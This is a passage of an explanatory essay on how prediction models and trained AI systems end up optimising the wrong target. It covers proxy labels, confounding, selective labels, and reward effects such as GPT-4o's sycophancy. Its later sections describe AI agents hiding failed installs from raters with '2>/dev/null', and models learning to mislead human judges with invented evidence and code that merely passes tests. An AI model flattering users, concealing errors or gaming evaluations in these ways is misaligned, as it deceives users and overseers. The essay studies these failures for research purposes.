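That expert would already have needed to know, among other things, what the label was, since a "risk score" could stand for many kinds of risk, and that the link between spending and illness differs enough by race to matter. Black patients cost more per year than White patients on average ($8,442 against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores, so an expert who looked only at those figures might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients. The disadvantage to Black patients appears only after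 adjusting for illness, because they had 1.9 active conditions on average and White patients had 1.2.

Many experts worked with cost scores like this one, which non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies also built. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a cost label, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. Both suggestions are conjecture, but the study does have evidence of what doctors did. They saw information from each patient's records alongside the score, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted illness in each band would have given 26.9%. Expert judgement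 therefore corrected only a small part of the bias, although administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for all of the shortfall.

### Choosing labels since 2019

Similar problems occur in public services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that evaluators in criminal justice often use re-arrest as a proxy for new crime. Coston gives the example of the British welfare department, which wanted to find fraud but used a label that covered any inaccurate claim, including honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the department's algorithm made more errors for some age and disability groups than for others.

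*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit that the authors' organisation, Eticas, completed in 2020 but its commissioners never released. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for the risk that somebody would violate their rights. The label was entry into a child protection programme that separates children from their families. Of five candidate labels, the developers chose the one the model could predict best, not the one closest to the harm. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never learns of them. The model's headline accuracy figure was 0.94 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking), but that figure measured how well it predicted separations. Choosing the most predictable label therefore improved the model's reported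 accuracy but made the model less suited to its purpose. Indigenous children also received higher scores than other children, even though the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status.

Methods for finding these failures have improved. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the hospital score using synthetic patient records that the original researchers had released. They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the recorded number. Overall the two nearly matched, at 1.35 and 1.36. But the score predicted too many conditions for healthier patients and 0.78 too few for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses. This group made up a third of the records, including about 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Some of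 the racial gap therefore arose because the score underestimated illness in very sick people of both races, although a gap remained between Black and White patients within the group. The analysis needed patients' features, outcomes and scores, but nothing from inside the model.

Developers can also compare labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that can identify the least distorted of the three labels in the hospital case from only 1,024 patient records. To use Coston's statistical test, someone must name an outcome the model should not predict, such as race. A model passes if its average error on that outcome is significantly larger than its error on every acceptable outcome. In an admissions example, a model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race.

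The hospital score might well have passed Coston's test with race as the forbidden outcome, because it predicted cost well and there is little sign that it predicted race well. To catch the failure, an auditor would have had to name high cost as the forbidden outcome and illness as the acceptable one, and anyone who thought to do that would already have suspected that the label measured the wrong thing.

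Changes in hospitals are harder to judge. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, and most of those used it partly to identify high-risk outpatients. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning, the share that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024. That is progress, but a hospital could have checked the 2019 score for bias by comparing it with patients' costs and found almost none.

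Cost labels still have defenders. *Finding the Right Five Percent* (Bacaj, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive at a company that sells care-management services, recommends projected cost as "a practical proxy for clinical severity". Bacaj argues that how illness is recorded varies widely between populations, which is a fair objection to counting diagnoses. Bacaj also argues that cost correlates strongly with patients' needs, but that was equally true of the score in 2019.

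US disclosure rules may be getting weaker. Federal certification rules required developers of health-record software to supply "model cards" with detailed information about the predictive tools in it. The federal health technology office, ONC, proposed removing that requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5). ONC has since issued a final rule that removes and revises certification requirements, but its summary doesn't specify what happened to model cards.

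Analysts are also starting to leave the choice of label to AI. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a study by Anthropic in which researchers randomly instructed AI agents to favour particular outcome measures. The expert analysts working with those agents chose the favoured measure 92% of the time.

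## What happens when the way data are collected distorts the outcomes they record?

The hospital cost score failed because its developers chose the wrong label. A model can also fail when the label is right and everyone records it correctly. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat those at lowest risk at home. One model contained a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. That was true of the patients in the records, but only because hospitals had given those with asthma unusually aggressive treatment.

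### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight prediction methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 findings from early in the patient's stay, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. It also recorded whether the patient died in hospital; about 11% did.

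The models did well when the researchers trained them on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For seven of the eight models, at most two people died among the tenth of test patients, about 435, that the model ranked most likely to survive.

However, the records covered only people whom doctors had admitted to hospital. To use the predictions for sending people home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they openly stated, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They considered it unethical to test this by sending patients home at random, because some severely ill people would have missed the hospital care they needed.

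*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia project in which one method produced readable rules, including "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)". Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides for his talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 46 findings recorded for each patient didn't include treatment, so nobody could have confirmed either explanation from the records alone.

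Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. Untreated, 20% of the patients with asthma and 10% of the others would die. Intensive care cuts the risk by three quarters, and the hospital gives it to every patient with asthma and to no one else. It then records 50 deaths among patients with asthma and 100 among the rest. A model trained on these records will predict that patients with asthma have half the risk of the others. If doctors rely on this prediction and send the patients with asthma home, 200 of them will die instead of 50.

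This is confounding by treatment: one group received different treatment from the other, so the records mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of the disease. The model estimated

P(death | asthma, the care these patients usually get) = 5%,

but the doctors needed to know

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%.

Recording who went to intensive care would not solve the problem, because no patient with asthma at this hospital went without it. If the unit were full and turned away 100 patients with asthma at random, about 20 would die, and their recorded death rate would match the true risk. If doctors instead turned away the 100 mildest cases, fewer would die, and the recorded death rate would still be lower than the true risk.

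### What a readable model can show

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk (0.5 is chance), against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each finding. The researchers still decided the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too and knew several ways to correct it, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same asthma pattern, they could correct it by changing one weight.

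Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a more accurate kind of readable model. It predicts risk from

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where y is 1 if the patient dies, g converts a probability to log-odds, β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a curve for a single finding and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of findings. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw any that seem wrong. The model ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression or random forests did, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had flagged in the original study.

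This is the strongest case for interpretability among the older examples. Accuracy tests had not exposed the asthma rule, but researchers could see it in a readable model before anyone used the predictions on patients. Because the neural networks had learned from the same kind of records, the researchers also had good reason to distrust them without looking inside.

The model showed that, in these records, a patient with asthma was less likely to die than an otherwise similar patient without it, but it could not show whether relying on that association would be a mistake. Suppose a second invented hospital sends nobody to intensive care, and its patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death because they are less ill when they arrive. Like the first, it records 50 deaths among 1,000 patients with asthma and 100 among 1,000 without. If the two sets of records match in every other way, the same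 training will produce the same model, but sending the patients with asthma home would lead to 50 deaths at the second hospital and 200 at the first.

Caruana and colleagues recognised the problem because they knew how dangerous asthma is for someone with pneumonia and how hospitals treat such patients. They were less sure about chest pain and chronic lung disease. They suspected that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate further before changing the model. They also warned against reading the model's curves as causal effects, since some would change if the model included different findings.

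As with the cost score, whether the rule needs correcting depends on who uses it. In the slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

Even after someone spots the rule, the model doesn't contain the correct replacement. In the first invented hospital, removing the asthma term from a model that used only asthma would leave it giving everyone the average risk of 7.5%, still far below the 20% risk of a patient with asthma who goes home. The repaired model would also be less accurate than the dangerous one on new patients from the same hospital, because those with asthma would still be going to intensive care and surviving.

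Much newer models have the same problem. *FlatASCEND* (2026) describes a model that generates sequences of clinical events. Its developers tested whether the model gave drugs their expected effects, and four of the results went in the wrong direction. For example, insulin lowers blood glucose, but the model associated it with higher glucose because doctors prescribe it to people whose glucose is high. The model also associated steroids with more deaths from sepsis, probably because doctors give steroids to sicker patients. The developers could identify these errors because they already knew from other evidence what the drugs should do.

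### When only some outcomes exist

The pneumonia records at least contained an outcome for every patient. Often an earlier decision determines whether there will be an outcome to record. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) notes that judges in the United States decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. The court can find out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this difficulty its name.

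The released defendants are not a random sample. A judge may have noticed something in court that no database contains, such as a supportive family. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that release can also depend on whether the defendant pays bail, so who ends up in the sample depends partly on money.

Lending works the same way. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a graduate student on a model for small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model or the loan officer was right when the model would have rejected someone the officer had approved. But if the officer had rejected someone the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment to check.

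Suppose, with invented numbers, that loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and the model would approve 700, including 550 of the same people. Of those 550, 50 defaulted. The officers rejected the other 150 people the model would approve, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If they all repaid, the model's default rate would be about 7%, and if they all defaulted, it would be about 29%. We could learn from the model's weights which 150 people it would approve, but not whether they would repay.

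### Why held-out accuracy misses the gap

Developers usually test a model on held-out cases, set aside from the same records before training. If the records include only people who received a loan or a medical test, so do the held-out cases. Training and testing both concern P(Y | X, S = 1), the chance of outcome Y given inputs X among cases with a recorded outcome (S = 1). A hospital that wants to use the model on untested patients needs P(Y | X, S = 0), the same chance among cases without a recorded outcome. Collecting more records of the same kind makes estimates of the first probability more precise but provides no information about the second.

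Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a gap of this kind in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of a heart attack or a related emergency. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with an invasive test that passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries, so the records contain labels only for patients they chose to test. The researchers trained three models on tested patients from an American emergency department to predict who would soon receive a stent or bypass. They trained other models on patients from a Chinese hospital, who had all had the invasive test too, to predict particular diagnoses. They then ran every model on American patients who had received neither the invasive test nor a stress test, and checked who had a major heart problem or died within 30 days.

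| Training target | Ranking of tested patients (stent or bypass) | Ranking of untested patients (major heart problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass, ST-MEM model | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| Stent or bypass, ECGFounder model | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| Stent or bypass, ECGFlow model | 0.740 | 0.381 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

The three models that scored best on tested patients did worse than chance on untested ones. A developer choosing by accuracy on tested patients would have rejected the blocked-artery model, which ranked untested patients most accurately. Some drop between the two columns would not be surprising, because they measure different outcomes and a major heart problem is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis. But that can't explain why the models differed so much on untested patients, where all were judged on the same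 patients and outcome.

Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that some heart disease, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors rarely give the invasive test to someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore becomes a sign of hidden disease.

We can illustrate this effect with the testing rules from the simulation and an invented 10% rate of hidden disease. Alarming symptoms occur in 90% of people with hidden disease and 10% of everyone else. Doctors test 90% of people with alarming symptoms or a clearly abnormal ECG, and 5% of people with neither. Of 1,000 people with normal ECGs, doctors test about 203, of whom about 82 have hidden disease. That is 40%, compared with 10% of tested people with abnormal ECGs. A model trained on the tested patients therefore learns to associate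 a normal ECG with hidden disease, although only about 2% of the 797 untested people with normal ECGs have it.

Among the patients the model learned from, a normal ECG really does go with hidden disease, so the model's calculation is correct. The simulation used exact probabilities instead of a trained model, and the ranking of untested patients still reversed. An inspector who saw that a normal ECG raised the predicted risk might well find it odd, as doctors did with asthma, but would need to know how the hospital chose patients for testing to explain it.

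Sometimes a decision hides one outcome by causing another. Many patients are in a coma after their heart stops, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because treatment was withdrawn or another fatal event, such as organ failure, occurred first. If developers label all 1,429 as having no chance of recovery, their model largely learns to predict when doctors will withdraw life support.

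Several experts had separately estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues compared two neural networks that ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with scores of 0.882 and 0.884. For the patients whose treatment was withdrawn, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5. But the second had learned from the experts' estimates of similar patients, and its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were much less accurate. The experts may also share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment, so a prediction that matches their estimates may still be wrong.

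Checking a model's accuracy again after hospitals start using it may not help either. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that predicts poor survival for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the hospital then stops offering these patients a machine that oxygenates their blood, more of them die and the prediction looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still rank patients well after deployment.

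### Assumptions and experiments that can fill the gap

A common remedy is to give more weight to kinds of people who are underrepresented in the records. If a lender approved one in five applicants with a certain income and credit history, each approved applicant of that kind counts five times. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) explains that this works if the recorded characteristics fully account for past decisions. If officers also relied on their impressions in interviews, the approved applicants may differ from the rejected ones in ways that weighting by income and credit history can't correct. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, weighting by the ECG alone didn't prevent the reversal, but weighting by the true chance of being tested, including the effect of symptoms that weren't among the model's inputs, restored a useful ranking.

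The method also needs some observed outcomes for every kind of person. If a lender rejected everyone under 21, it has no repayment outcomes from that group to count more heavily. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers when both conditions hold, but only partial answers when judges may have seen information that isn't in the records.

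Retraining on newly accepted cases can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining then favours the most extreme version of the model that the rules allow, because nobody sees the outcomes that might have counted against it.

Differences between decision-makers can provide a natural experiment. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict one releases 800. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 900, remove the 100 whom an algorithm ranks as riskiest, and count how many of the remaining 800 failed to return to court. If the count is lower than for the strict judge's 800, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. *The Selective Labels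 Problem* introduced this approach, called contraction. It relies on random assignment to make the two groups of defendants comparable, and researchers can't use it to learn what would have happened to the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

Researchers can also run an experiment while leaving people in charge of the decisions. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested giving randomly chosen doctors access to the pneumonia predictions, then comparing them with the other doctors on how all their patients fare and how many stay at home. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows what such a trial can establish when some outcomes remain hidden.

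Suppose two groups of loan officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applicants, and only one group sees an AI's recommendations. The unaided officers approve 600 people, of whom 40 default, and the aided officers approve 580, of whom 30 default. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. But because the applicants were assigned at random, both groups should include about the same number who would default if approved, so the aided officers must have rejected about 10 more of them. The aided officers also approved 550 people who repaid, compared with 560 for the unaided officers, so they rejected about 10 more people who would have repaid. This assumes that an applicant's behaviour depends on whether they get the loan and not on how the officer reached the decision.

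The trial can therefore measure the effect of showing officers the AI's advice, but not exactly how well the AI would do alone, because the AI might approve applicants whom both groups of officers would reject. D'Amour explains that combining the results from both groups narrows the range of possible answers more than comparing the AI with either group separately, but some uncertainty remains unless somebody lends to the applicants both groups would reject or assumes something further about them.

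## What happens when the reward favours something nobody intended?

The hospital cost score and the pneumonia models learned from records of past events. In reinforcement learning, developers define success themselves by choosing a reward. OpenAI has described two cases in which its rewards led a model to develop a habit that nobody had asked for. The company reported no bug in either case, although bugs can also misdirect a reward, for example by including reasoning in the scoring that developers meant to exclude.

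### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too inclined to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in ChatGPT, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement about these events, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

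The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 4 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If only the primary signal counts, the frank answer wins by 8 to 6. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the reward, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8, and training makes flattery more likely.

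OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting results. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each model before launch said that it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

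The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. They measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and the model had just been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings. Checking the hospital score against patients' costs had the same weakness.

None of the checks before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk and had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also says it had not fully recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good, and to try some models on volunteers first.

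An inspector with the new weights could have found the flattery, most simply by showing the model some bad ideas and reading its replies. Sycophancy can also correspond to a direction in a model's activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such a direction from a model early in its pretraining and added it to a chat version of Olmo 3, whose answers became more sycophantic.

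The inspector could not have told from the weights whether the thumbs ratings, the memory changes or the fresher data were responsible. Even OpenAI, which had the training records, offered only an early assessment that each may have contributed. The inspector also could not have told from the weights whether the flattery was a mistake. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but a company selling an app that cheers people up might have been pleased with the same model.

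### How a bias in approval grows

Thumbs ratings can favour agreement even if most people who give them want the truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a bias passes from ratings to a reward and then to a model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on a reward learned from people's judgements.)

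Developers usually train a model to increase its reward without moving too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, the result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)),

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward and β sets how hard training pushes. Each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

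For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every answer that corrects the user. With β = 0.5, the trained model agrees 29% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. The reward has the same modest bias in both cases, but harder training makes the model agree much more often. If the starting model never agreed with the false belief, the bias would have no effect, because there would be no probability of agreeing to multiply.

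Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is in publicly available reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on the rest. A reward can therefore favour the truth on most prompts and still make a model more sycophantic on a large minority.

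The researchers also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer. Someone with a false belief is likely to ask questions that reflect it and to approve of answers that agree with it, whereas an independent rater might not hold the belief. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so if the conjecture is right, those ratings are an especially risky source of rewards. Examining the ratings with tools for auditing preference data could help test this, but the finished model doesn't contain the ratings.

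### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's second case was mostly harmless, but the company investigated it in more detail. Its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced the habit to a reward.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but both words were still rare enough that nobody was especially alarmed.

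The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4. This time staff compared answers given under different settings. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, Nerdy, came with a system prompt that asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%. The relative rate was therefore

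(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78,

so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

That comparison left two possible explanations. A prompt that asks for playful language might produce more goblins by itself, or training might have taught the model that goblins were a good way to follow the prompt. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared how each reward signal had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how it had scored answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures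 in 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited. Since the answers were written for the same task, the prompt could not explain the difference in scores.

However, goblins also appeared in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written with it. Staff measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the model learned the habit with the prompt and carried it over to answers without it. OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the reward, so the evidence that the habit carried over is weaker than the evidence that the reward favoured goblins.

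Staff searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Developers sometimes reuse a model's own answers as training examples, so a habit that one reward encouraged can end up in the next model's training data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it still used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. Staff noticed the same habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex and added an instruction to the prompt to suppress it.

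An inspector with only the weights could have measured how readily the model produced the word "goblin", but would have needed a baseline to compare that with. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the text needs, and notes that identifying one requires observing it repeatedly in comparable contexts. A single goblin in an answer could be a good joke. The inspector could have seen the increase directly if given the weights of an earlier model, and could have seen that the Nerdy prompt made goblins more likely if given that prompt.

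Getting from there to the reward would have been much harder. The prompt asked for playfulness, so an inspector might reasonably have concluded that the model was just following instructions. With GPT-5.5, the inspector would not even have had the Nerdy option as a clue, because ChatGPT no longer offered it. OpenAI found the cause from training answers, the scores they had received and the data for later stages, none of which an inspector could read from the finished weights. The weights also could not show that the designers had wanted a playful style but not these particular creatures.

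It also helped OpenAI that "goblin" is easy to search for. If the Nerdy reward had favoured slightly overconfident explanations instead, staff would have had no single word to count.

### When raters see only part of the work

Some AI agents run commands, search the web and edit files, and the people who rate them may see only a summary of what they did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent trained on these people's approval can be rewarded for hiding its mistakes.

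In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that depends on it. If the installation fails, the log, which is all the rater sees, normally shows an error message. But the agent can add "2>/dev/null" to its command, which discards error messages.

Suppose that installing the driver and stopping is worth 1 point to the user, and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation leaves the user with −4, or −5 if the agent hid the error. When the log shows that the driver was installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. If the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is q, the log appears to be worth

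(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q.

A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding the failure looks better to the rater whenever 1 − 6q > −4, or q < 5/6, where q is the rater's probability that a silent log conceals a failure. Training therefore favours concealment until the rater is more than 83% sure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's three options compare as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value if q = 50% | Apparent value if q = 90% |
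|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

A moderately suspicious rater gives the highest rating to an agent that hides errors, even though logging them is better for the user. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent earns a higher rating by making the rater overestimate its work. The agent does not have to intend to deceive.

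A very suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the driver, because stopping is worth 1 while trying and logging errors is worth −2.5 on average. But if the rater's q is 90%, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, so training favours the attempt that will probably fail. The agent does worse work to show that it has nothing to hide, which the researchers call overjustification.

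They prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever training on the ratings favours a worse agent over the truly best one. An agent's apparent value is its true value, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. So if one agent looks better than another but is worse, it must be overestimated more, underestimated less, or both. The proof assumes that each situation always looks the same to the rater.

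If developers know what raters can see and what they believe about the rest, they can account for this in training. In a small simulation, doing so led to the best choice in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. But the ratings may still lack some information. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so ratings based on that log can't show whether the user minds errors being discarded, however many ratings there are. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of modelling raters' beliefs, and *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) proposes a remedy for cases where evaluators see only part of what an agent did.

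Anyone who inspected the agent could see it adding "2>/dev/null" to its commands. Human programmers do this too, often for good reasons, so the agent might have copied the habit from code on the internet. An investigator would need to know what the raters saw to find out whether the agent learned the habit from their approval. Whether the habit matters depends on the user, since somebody who likes short logs may not object.

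### Models that get better at convincing people

Raters can also miss mistakes in work they see in full, because they lack the time or knowledge to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes this worse.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general comparisons of chatbot answers. In the second, a coding model wrote programs. People who check programs often try a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

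They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, using 250 questions for each task. The judges had 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They did not know which outputs came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
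|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges approved more of the models' outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more correct, if at all. In the question task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain why the judges made more mistakes.

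The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, but it did little better than chance. The same method had worked almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. One possible reason is that a model rewarded for passing two simple tests may not represent the difference between a correct program and one that merely passes, which would leave the probe with nothing to find. The result covers only one kind of probe, so other methods might do better.

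Later work has cast serious doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. The code cut the passages so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and it left the passage out of the reward model's input. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not measure correctness, so training could mainly improve how convincing the answers sounded. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the question-answering experiments, accuracy rose and they found no evidence for the original claim.

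They also switched to a newer model and did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe. Wen's team replied that hiding the passage from the reward model was meant to imitate people who have no time to read it. That is a fair description of some raters, but hiding the passage makes the experiment a test of judges who can't check the facts, which is much closer to the case of the hidden error messages than to ordinary training. The dispute also depended on details of the training code that nobody could have recovered from the final weights.

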